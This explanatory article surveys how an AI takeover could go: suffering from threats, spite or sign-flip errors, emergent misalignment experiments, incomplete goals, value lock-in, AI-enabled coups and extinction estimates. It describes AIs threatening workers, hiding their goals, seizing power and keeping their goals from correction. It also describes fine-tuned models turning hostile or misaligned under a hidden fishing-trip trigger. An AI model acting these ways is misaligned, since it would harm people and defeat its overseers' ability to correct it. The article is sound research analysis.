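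This kind of disaster requires at least two powerful parties that cannot overpower each other, one of which cares about suffering. An AI with complete control would have nobody left to threaten, unless it met aliens. AIs might also be better than governments at avoiding failed threats. If they can inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, each could check the other's policy before committing to its own.

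An AI could also threaten people. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Jon Leighton and David Veldran, 2026) lists inflicting suffering to enforce obedience among the risks from misaligned AI. This is most plausible while an AI still needs human workers. It would be dreadful for those workers, but it would become an s-risk only if it lasted for an extremely long time or the AI later created many more victims.

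### Suffering as a goal

An AI might instead want others to suffer, or want something close to it. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, a research plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor defines spite as a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences. Vengefulness is spite towards those the AI believes have wronged it. She also worries about AIs that tend to make large threats, escalate conflicts or punish wrongdoers too harshly, which would make failed threats more likely and more damaging.

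Training could produce spite by accident in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose two AIs divide ten points between them in every round. An AI that wants as many points as possible behaves the same as one that wants its opponent to have as few as possible, so developers can't tell from the scores which one they have trained. The difference would appear only in a new situation, such as a choice between five points for each side and four for itself with none for its opponent. The first AI would take the five points, and the spiteful one would take the four.

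The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether training on such games leads to spite elsewhere, but it had not published the results as of its review of 2025. AIs could also pick up vengefulness by imitating people, and the Center's guide gives Bing's Sydney character as an example.

Even a spiteful AI would not necessarily cause suffering on a vast scale. It could frustrate people's preferences by taking their property or killing them, and once they were dead it would have no one left to harm. To cause suffering on that scale, it would have to keep its victims alive or want to create new ones.

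### Missing the target by a little

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI is more likely to care about suffering, whether to prevent it or to cause it, if its developers were trying to teach it human values. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses the term "near miss" for a case in which developers almost succeed, but the small remaining error makes the result disastrous.

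In the first, which he calls SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect mathematical description of everything people value, *V*, and its developers tell it to make *V* as large as possible. Then a cosmic ray hits the computer and changes *V* to −*V*. The AI now makes *V* as small as possible, which means filling every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider worst. A more accurate description of human values would make the outcome worse, because it would specify more precisely what people consider worst.

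Error-correcting memory can deal with cosmic rays, and Tomasik is slightly more worried about human mistakes, such as a missing minus sign. He gives an everyday example from the 2016 American presidential election, when hackers sent a fake security warning to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. An aide asked the campaign's computer staff about it, and one of them replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The two missing letters helped the hackers get in, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

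Tomasik's second case, MisconfiguredMinds, is less extreme and, he thinks, perhaps slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it has a slightly wrong idea of what a happy mind is. The brains it builds are a little abnormal and suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each region of space would contain far less suffering than in the flipped-sign case, because the AI isn't trying to cause any, but it would try to create as many minds as possible.

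Extending compassion to animals could make this second case worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the resources it needs for one person. If people had persuaded it to value a cow more than 1/28 as much as a person, it might fill the universe with unhappy cows rather than unhappy people. Anyone who valued cows that much would consider this worse.

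Sotala and Gloor describe a similar danger for AIs that learn values by studying human behaviour and history. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause "improper" dreams, and they thought preventing these was more important than preventing pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such attitudes might share most human values and still permit a great deal of suffering.

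Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue first rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. If nobody did any research on alignment, AIs would pursue something like paperclips, and a near miss would be practically impossible. If the research succeeded perfectly, there would be no miss at all. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so more research increases it up to that point and reduces it afterwards.

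A simple model produces a curve like this. Let *a* be the chance that developers get an AI to aim at human values at all, and suppose their chance of then making a serious error is 1 − *a*, because the same skill helps with both. The chance of a near miss is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 9% when *a* is 10%, 25% when *a* is 50%, and 9% again when *a* is 90%. Tomasik gives no figures, and nobody knows where the real peak is or which side of it the world is on. The curve also leaves out every other cause of suffering and the good that a successful project would do.

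### A chance of one in a million

A near miss might be a serious concern even if it were extremely unlikely. The universe today probably contains very little suffering compared with what an AI could create. Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is possible. An AI that opposed suffering could then remove at most that millionth. If an error flipped the sign of its goal, it would instead bring about all the suffering that is possible.

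Let *d* be the share of possible suffering that the future would contain by default, and let *p* be the chance that an AI built to oppose suffering ends up maximizing it. If all goes well, there is none. The expected amount is therefore *d* without such an AI and *p* with it, so building it makes things worse on average whenever

*p* > *d*.

If *d* is one in a million, a one in 100,000 chance of a flip would multiply the expected suffering by ten, while a one in ten million chance would cut it by nine-tenths.

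If an error flipped the sign of an AI's goal, the AI would minimize what it was meant to maximize. This would do little harm by the standards of somebody who wants more of a rare thing. Hardly any of the universe is made of paperclips, so an AI that mistakenly minimized them would destroy very few, while one that correctly maximized them would make an astronomical number. A paperclip enthusiast could therefore accept an enormous chance of a flip. So could somebody who cared only about creating happiness and gave no weight to suffering. But an AI designed to increase happiness and reduce suffering would, with its sign flipped, be as bad as one designed only to reduce suffering.

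The conclusion depends entirely on the chance of a flip and the share of the possible suffering that the default future would hold, and nobody knows either number. If the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, the chance of a flip would have to exceed one in a thousand for the conclusion to hold. The calculation also assumes that a single formula defines the AI's goal, so that one error can reverse it. Today's language models have no such formula, although their training uses numerical scores with a sign that a programmer can get wrong. Developers can check for this mistake, for example by having separate teams write the goal independently.

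Tomasik has no settled opinion on whether the chance of a flip makes concern about suffering harmful overall. He suspects that this concern is quite positive, at least among people who can go on to study questions like this one, but he is less sure about deliberately writing it into an AI's goals.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses cause more suffering overall than other outcomes. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, while nothing in a paperclip maximizer's goals would stop it from simulating torture to learn something useful. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might create far fewer sentient creatures than a well-aligned one, and so cause less suffering. But the sign flip and similar errors could be so terrible that they outweigh everything else, even if they are very unlikely. Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to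 have a firm view.

### The night the sign flipped

A sign error of this kind has happened on a tiny scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write text that people would rate highly. The model received a reward based on human ratings and a penalty if its writing drifted too far from ordinary language. While reorganizing the code, somebody introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward.

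On its own, this would usually have produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while being optimized for the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

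The incident supports part of Tomasik's argument. One mistake reversed the model's objective but left its abilities intact, so it was trained toward what the developers had said to avoid. The incident also shows that an obvious failure can go on for hours if nobody is watching. The team suggested letting any rater stop the training, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt the line.

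The flipped-sign case is much weaker evidence about disasters. The model produced obscene text and hurt nobody, and anyone who read a page of its output would have known that something was wrong. For a flipped sign to cause vast suffering, the AI would have to seize power before anyone noticed the error, or realize that it should hide its goals. We also can't estimate from one known case how often such errors happen, let alone whether the chance in a future system is above or below one in a million.

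### Bad code and villains

Evidence about malice comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in many other ways. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security holes and no warning about them. When they asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for the eradication of humanity.

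Most of the model's answers were not like this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight questions and 6% on a separate set of 48. Betley's team picked the eight questions because they produced interesting behaviour, but fixed the 48 in advance, so 6% is the fairer figure.

The team's most informative control used the same faulty code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. With this version, the misalignment largely disappeared. The model seemed to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code, and not just from the code. This control now looks less conclusive, because Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after the classroom version if the test questions contained reminders of the training.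 In the 14-billion-parameter model that Nadaf studied, the classroom code produced at least as many bad answers as the ordinary insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect without training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice stayed aligned. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, also caused the problem when bad advice scored higher.

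Wang and colleagues then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns, and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web documents for the likely source and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

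This suggests that language models learn to imitate villains from ordinary human writing, and that a small amount of bad training can trigger the imitation. For example, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed them. A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life before shooting them. At least in writing, the second copy comes very close to Taylor's definition of vengefulness.

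### How much malice is there?

The effect occurs in some models but is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families it tested, including two large Qwen models.

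*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026), the broadest comparison so far, covers eight open models and 13 training datasets. It measures eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, while control models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. The two newest models were the least affected, though Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little only because its unusual design kept the training method from altering much of the model. Deception increased more consistently than any other behaviour. Hostility to humans rose by between 0 and 0.462, depending on the model.

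Some of the measured misalignment may have little to do with malice. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material. They counted 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters, and 4.5% after training on toilet humour. These rates are close to the original 6%, although the models and tests differed. When the team rescored one collection of answers using different judges and cut-off rules, the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect very sensitive to small details of the training data.

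This misalignment is also fairly easy to prevent or reverse, at least on the surface. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it appeared late in training, and that stopping early avoided it while keeping an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues removed it with about 200 good examples. But Dubiński and colleagues showed that it can remain hidden. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

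None of these experiments shows that a model wants anyone to suffer. The models wrote cruel sentences but had no power over anyone, and a model that imitates a villain in one answer may be pleasant in the next. Still, an AI with real power could do enormous harm just by continuing to act like a villain. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which took part in the original research, considers malicious personas especially worrying because a malicious AI might hurt people as an end in itself, while an indifferent one has no reason to.

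The experiments also make Tomasik's near miss a little more plausible. A model that has learned in detail how to be good has also learned what the opposite looks like. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that began with better alignment tended to lose more of it, though they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any further training. A small change in training can therefore have an effect similar to flipping a sign, even if nobody makes a mistake in a formula. So far, though, these changes have made models misbehave only some of the time, and have not produced a model that consistently pursued the reverse of human values.

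### Why it may never happen

The basic reason for optimism is that suffering is a very specific outcome that most goals don't require. Many people would work hard for a wonderful future, but hardly anyone wants a horrible one for its own sake. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists to prevent s-risks, considers the worst of these much less likely than human extinction. It also accepts in its guide that there is no direct evidence for them, since nothing on this scale has ever happened.

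A capable AI should also have better tools than minds that feel pain. Evolution could only modify existing animals, but an engineer can design a thermostat that corrects a room's temperature without feeling cold, and an AI could presumably give a robot a damage sensor that works the same way. Ben West, whose argument Sotala and Gloor discuss, says that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in factory farms because this produces meat efficiently, and would stop if growing meat from cells were more efficient. Machines have similarly reduced the demand for forced labour. West admits that efficiency could also favour suffering in some cases, for example if people wanted game worlds full of realistic characters to fight.

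Carl Shulman has argued that happiness might outweigh suffering even if some civilizations deliberately created both. If intense pleasure and intense pain take equal amounts of energy to produce, a slight tendency towards kindness would be enough to make happiness outweigh suffering. But this requires somebody kind to have a share of the power. A paperclip maximizer in sole control would create no happiness to offset whatever suffering its work involved. And even a universe with more happiness than suffering could count as an s-risk.

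These arguments are most convincing about suffering as a goal, which would require an unusual combination of errors. They are less reassuring about suffering as a by-product, which requires only indifference, and most people who worry about unaligned AI already expect that. Even a small part of the AI's work could involve a vast number of suffering minds. If it controlled 10^20 stars and used a billionth of its computing power to simulate conscious creatures, those simulations would have the power of 100 billion stars. In a universe this large, an AI could easily spare people, but a tiny part of its activity could also contain more suffering than all of history.

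Whether unaligned AI would cause suffering on a vast scale depends mostly on which programs can suffer. If only elaborate minds can, an AI that engineers carefully would rarely need to build one, and accidental suffering might be limited to a few detailed simulations. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI could hardly avoid creating them in enormous numbers, although each might suffer much less than a person. Nobody has a reliable test for suffering in any program, so experiments on today's models can't yet show which view is closer to the truth.

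## How could a future with people alive and well still lose most of its value?

The future could lose most of its value without an AI making anyone suffer. If the AI's goal included only some of what people value, such as staying alive and feeling happy, people could live on in a future that lacked the rest.

### What happens to a value that the goal leaves out

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) open *Consequences of Misaligned AI* with this myth, then build a mathematical model of incomplete goals. In the model, people care about several features of the world and want more of each, but they can describe only some of them to an AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the features compete for limited resources, that the AI always prefers more of every feature in its goal, and that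 it keeps changing the world until it gets as close as it can to the highest score its goal allows.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the AI's goal ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because if a missing feature were still above its minimum, the AI could raise its score by cutting that feature slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature in its goal. The world could not then have reached its final state.

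In a simple example, an AI manages 300 units of resources for a society that values health, pleasure and discovery. Each of the three earns points equal to the square root of the units spent on it, so every extra unit adds less than the last. The best plan is to spend 100 units on each, for a total of 30 points (10 + 10 + 10). The society starts with 81 units on each and 57 units idle, which gives it 27 points. The AI's developers tell it to increase health and pleasure but forget to mention discovery.

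If the AI uses the idle resources first, the total rises to 29.9 points and everyone is pleased. Then it closes the laboratories and observatories and spends their 81 units on health and pleasure as well. The society now spends 150 units each on health and pleasure and none on discovery, and its total falls to 24.5 points, fewer than it started with.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their own example, a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, but include only the first two in its goal. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with any other two features.

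The loss in the three-feature example is fairly small, since the society keeps 82% of the best possible total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that driving a feature to its minimum may not be a mistake. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the total falls below any given level. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing feature must be able to get extremely bad. A person's experience could be such a feature because it can get much worse than feeling nothing, whereas discovery can't fall below zero.

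The loss also depends on how the features combine. If health and pleasure are worthless without discovery, multiplying the three scores makes more sense than adding them. The society then starts at 729 (9 × 9 × 9) out of a possible 1,000 and ends at zero, although its people are healthier and happier than ever.

The first theorem applies whichever feature is missing, so it supports predictions of both extinction and distortion. If the developers had forgotten health, the AI would have driven health to its minimum, killing everyone, and created pleasure and discovery in other minds. But "keep people alive" is one of the first things anyone would think to include. The closer developers come to success, the more likely the missing value is something subtler.

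Nobody gives a modern AI a list of the features that make a future valuable, and those features often support one another. An AI that cared only about health would still fund medical research, though perhaps not astronomy. It would preserve other things people value for as long as they were useful for health.

People can also correct an incomplete goal if they keep the power to change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the AI doesn't waste resources, people can keep gaining by repeatedly changing its goal to the features that matter most to them at the time. They have to update the goal often enough to keep up with the AI, and it must not stop them. If the AI can also leave every unlisted feature unchanged, suitable revisions eventually lead to the best possible state. In the example, people would need to add discovery to the goal before the laboratories closed.

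### How fragile is value?

Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, writing that any future not shaped by a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". One of his examples was an early version of the endlessly repeated "best" day. He also argued that an AI that valued feelings but not their causes could make everyone feel that they had found love, helped a friend or made a great discovery when none of it had happened. An AI that valued everything except consciousness could make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible. He thought any one of several errors could destroy nearly all value, but not that every error would.

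Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence need not find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is a particular habit that evolution happened to produce. An efficient optimizer explores only while it is likely to find something better. A diner with no love of novelty might try 20 restaurants and then order the best dish at every meal for the rest of her life, without making a mistake by her own standards. If no powerful agent wants novelty, nobody will restore it once it is lost.

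The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this view in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). The best general argument he found for it is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. A slightly wrong goal may favour the same outcomes as the right one in familiar situations. But a superintelligence can search a far wider range of possibilities for the one that scores highest on its own goal, and there the two goals may disagree. In the worst case, the future it chose would be no better for people than a random arrangement of matter.

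Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of small differences. Each removes an entire value, while an AI might instead have every human value in slightly wrong proportions.

In the three-feature example, an AI that gives discovery half the weight it deserves will spend about 33 units on it and 133 on each of the others. People then get 96% of the best possible result if the scores are added, and 77% if they are multiplied. If the AI gives discovery a tenth of the proper weight, those figures fall to 86% and 18%.

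Diminishing returns limit these losses. Without them, an AI that undervalued discovery by just 1% would devote no resources to it, as if its goal had left discovery out.

An AI's goal can be slightly wrong everywhere and still be safe. If the AI scores every possible future within 5 points of the correct score, the future it scores highest can be at most 10 points worse than the best one, however powerful the AI is. This is because it can overrate its top choice by at most 5 points and underrate the best future by at most 5. But developers can only check the AI's scores for situations they can describe or test. The AI might be off by 1 point in all of those and by 90 in a future nobody has imagined. Whether a small error is disastrous therefore depends largely on how well the AI's values carry over to unfamiliar cases.

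Carlsmith points out that the same worry applies to people. He quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then part. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity. But if they took their principles to the extreme, the utilitarians might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers might have everyone sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition or blissful illusions, so by Yudkowsky's standards they would ruin the future too. If any difference in values is enough to ruin the future, a person can't trust even her own later self, because reading a good book may change her values.

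Carlsmith thinks a great many people, if they controlled the future, would make it much better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, values can differ somewhat without everything being lost, which is mildly encouraging about AIs that learn from people. But people share similar brains and upbringings, and an AI that matches their behaviour in training may differ from them far more than they differ from one another. His claim about people is also untested at full scale, because no one has ever had that much power.

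### One bad factor

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025) extends the concern to futures that people run themselves. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this society could be missing most of the value it might have achieved.

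On one scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a future in which things go exceptionally well has a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. A future falls short of this if a coin toss between the exceptionally good future and extinction would be better.

A happy society could fall short because of how it treated digital minds. If people owned them like software, those minds might have far worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds had full voting rights, they might multiply until they outvoted everyone else. That would be a disaster if something about human values is specially important.

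People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think only conscious experience matters, while others also value knowledge, friendship and beauty. Today both groups would recommend much the same help for a sick or lonely person. A civilization that could design new minds would have to choose between the two views. It might fill space with "happiness machines" that feel bliss and never learn or choose anything. The first group would consider this future nearly ideal, but if the second group is right, it would lose almost all of its potential value.

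Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several such factors. If so, fairly good scores on every factor can still multiply to a low value, and one very low score can remove most of the value of an otherwise excellent future.

| Scores on five factors | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on each | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 on each | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 on each | 0.70 | 0.17 |
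| 1 on four, 0.1 on the other | 0.82 | 0.10 |

They also imagine choosing each of the five scores at random between 0 and 1. The average product is then about 0.03. A future that beats three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them scores about 0.48. If 0.48 is treated as the best achievable score, only about 1.5% of futures reach even half of it.

These figures depend heavily on the factors being independent, but a civilization that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about happiness. At the opposite extreme, where all five scores are always equal, the average product rises to 0.17 and about 13% of futures are mostly great by the same test. Real futures probably lie between these extremes.

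It is also only an assumption that the factors multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person who has everything except good mental health. Severe depression can spoil such a life, but few people would call it worthless. One bad factor may therefore do more damage than addition implies, but less than multiplication implies.

### Are good futures really so hard to reach?

Many people would consider the common-sense utopia a triumph. They care mainly that people can live the lives they want, and don't mind much what those lives are. Moorhouse and MacAskill call an ethical view "easygoing" if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly ideal, and "fussy" if it counts very few.

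They concede that fussy views have strange consequences. If using twice as many stars equally well is always twice as good, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. (They estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, while Nesov cites 4 billion.) Someone with this view should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Hardly anyone would take that gamble, which suggests that there is some limit to how good things can get, beyond which more stars add little.

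Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a limit doesn't make most views easygoing. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may already contain countless alien civilizations, humanity would move the total only a tiny distance along the curve. Over that distance the curve is almost a straight line, so twice as many stars would again be about twice as good.

The limit might instead apply only to humanity's own contribution, in which case the result depends on how one counts harm. One method sets separate limits for good and bad things. If a single happy solar system gets more than halfway to the limit for good, a single miserable one should get more than halfway to the limit for bad. A civilization with 10^22 stars would then fail to be mostly great if it let even one of its solar systems become miserable.

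The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, which does produce an easygoing view. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find its implications hard to believe. A future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough happy ones, would be no better than extinction, and adding one pleasant solar system would make it mostly great.

It is hard to believe, but so is preferring near-certain extinction to a common-sense utopia. The argument also applies only to views that can rank every gamble between possible futures. A person might reasonably say that a free and happy society is good enough and refuse to calculate what fraction of the ideal it achieves. The claim that such a society loses most possible value is strong for anyone who cares about the total amount of good in the universe, but much weaker for anyone who cares mainly about how people's lives go.

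Even on a fussy view, people might reach a narrow target by aiming at it. But according to the *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the series that includes the essay, the next instalment describes it as very possible that humanity will miss the target.

### How a mistake becomes permanent

Societies have often corrected terrible flaws. Slavery was legal across much of the world for thousands of years before people abolished it. A flawed future loses most of its value only if that kind of correction stops.

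In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of the world locked in when there is real uncertainty about its long-run form before a certain time and much less afterwards. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarizes how advanced AI could lock in a set of values. Suppose a government that dominates the world wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, and gives that AI control of the police and the army. It stores copies in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. Whenever the working AIs learn something new, an original copy checks that their aims haven't changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to rule on the American constitution.

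Even a perfect copy of the AI could have trouble with situations that the people who wrote the constitution never imagined. The original AI would have to extend old rules to new cases, where a small error in its values is most dangerous, and its copies would preserve that error.

Other technologies would remove the usual causes of change. Rulers who didn't age would never need successors. Parents could choose their children's values, and people could edit their own minds so they never lost their faith or left their party. Once a civilization had invented nearly everything, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power.

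Rulers wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40. A government with a 10% chance of losing power every decade would probably fall within 70 years. But if each period of rule were twice as long as the last and carried half the risk, starting from 10% in the first decade, the government would have about an 81% chance of ruling forever.

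MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variation in how valuable the future could be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than extinction and loss of power to AI.

An unaligned AI that took control would have a reason to keep its goals unchanged, even without a constitution requiring it to, so any mistake in those goals would be permanent unless the AI wanted people to correct them.

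Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that anything would last forever. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that a power that dominated Earth's civilization would still face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. That would be a long wait, and although the aliens might end a bad regime, they would have their own values and no particular reason to restore whatever it had left out.

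### An obedient AI in the hands of a few

A small group of people could also impose their values on everyone else with an AI that did exactly as they asked. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) think that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. A ruler with AI that outperformed human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design could depend much less on soldiers and officials.

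*Here Are The Pathways*, a post about the risk of lock-in, lists several ways to reach this kind of rule. An AI might be openly loyal to its owner, or a developer might secretly train it to favour someone. A government might use AI to watch everyone. The post also lists "successful alignment to bad values". Better methods for making AIs obedient would reduce the danger of an AI takeover, but they would also make AIs more reliable for an aspiring dictator to use against people.

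The result might not look like a dictatorship. MacAskill thinks the citizens would probably support their ruler sincerely, because the ruler would have chosen their values before they were born. There would be little need for secret police. The citizens would be healthy and cheerful, and none of them could explain what their society lacked.

MacAskill expects people who seize such power to be unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic, and perhaps to torture enemies for fun. A kinder dictator would still have no need to listen to critics. The world would also lose the benefits of compromise between people with different ideals. For example, one group might want to live close to Earth while another wanted as many stars as possible, wherever they were. If they shared power, the first group could trade distant galaxies for nearby stars, and both could get most of what they wanted. If one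 group's dictator ruled instead, the other group might get nothing.

A well-meaning ruler might plan to give up power once the world was safe, but MacAskill observes that doing so could seem morally reckless. A democrat and a fascist would each worry just as much that the other might take over later.

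## How likely is each outcome thought to be?

No AI has taken over the world, so nobody can calculate the chances of these outcomes from past cases. The available estimates are informed guesses, and many of them aren't directly comparable. Some forecasters assume that a takeover has happened and estimate what follows, while others include the chance that it never happens. A 25% chance of extinction implies a higher overall risk if it is the second kind of estimate.

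### Greenblatt's sum

Greenblatt gives the most detailed breakdown in his notes for Redwood Research, although he describes them as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. All his figures assume that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%, where extinction means that every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He finds Yudkowsky and Soares's view that everyone would almost certainly die implausible.

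| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |
| Total | 24%, or about 25% |

Adding the three probabilities slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts cases where more than one cause would lead to extinction. If the causes are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 77.5%, so the chance of extinction is 22.5%. The inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

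Greenblatt estimates the risk from industrial expansion in several steps. He thinks it 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, because they cared or because somebody else would reward them for it. He gives about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were in a hurry or competing with one another. People would then survive industrial expansion in 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, of cases. He raises this to about 75%, because the AIs might care much more than slightly, or might not want rapid industrial growth. In the other 25% of cases, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and in 15% it kills everyone.

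Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. But 15% is also the chance he gives that the AIs have no motive at all to spare people, and he expects everyone to die if such AIs have total power. If the 15% comes from this, the total chance of extinction depends far more on whether the AIs have a motive to spare people than on any other input. Lowering the chance of a motive from 85% to 50% raises the total from 22.5% to 54%. Doubling the danger from the takeover itself raises it only to 27%, and doubling the danger from AIs that want to kill people raises it to 26%.

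One reader of the notes thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would have even a small reason to let people live. Changing only that estimate in Greenblatt's method gives an 86–91% chance of extinction. Most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about whether an AI would have such a reason.

Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he expects an average of about 35% of people to die, many of them during the takeover. The expected share of humanity killed is then

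25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%,

or about four billion people. This figure is an average over very different outcomes, so it doesn't mean that an AI would probably kill every second person. It is also sensitive to the 35%, which is little more than a guess, since Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. If the average were 10%, expected deaths would fall to about a third of humanity, and if it were 60%, they would rise to 70%.

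### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin argued in 2026 that superintelligence will probably kill either almost no one or almost everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny number alive in zoo-like captivity. These figures include scenarios in which AI doesn't take over. If it does take over, he puts expected deaths at about 89% of humanity.

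His main analogy is with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill some passengers and spare others. He also argues that people would fight desperately if they saw that an AI was about to boil the oceans, so the AI would have to exterminate them or risk losing. Once armies, hospitals and power grids had failed, people would have little protection left, and deaths could rise suddenly.

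The plane crash analogy is weak for many kinds of disaster. Everyone on an airliner hits the ground at the same speed, but eight billion people live in very different places, and even the worst plagues and wars in history killed only part of a population. The analogy works better for an AI that makes the whole planet too hot for humans. The argument about resistance is strongest for an AI only somewhat more powerful than humanity, because one with total power could confine people or ignore them.

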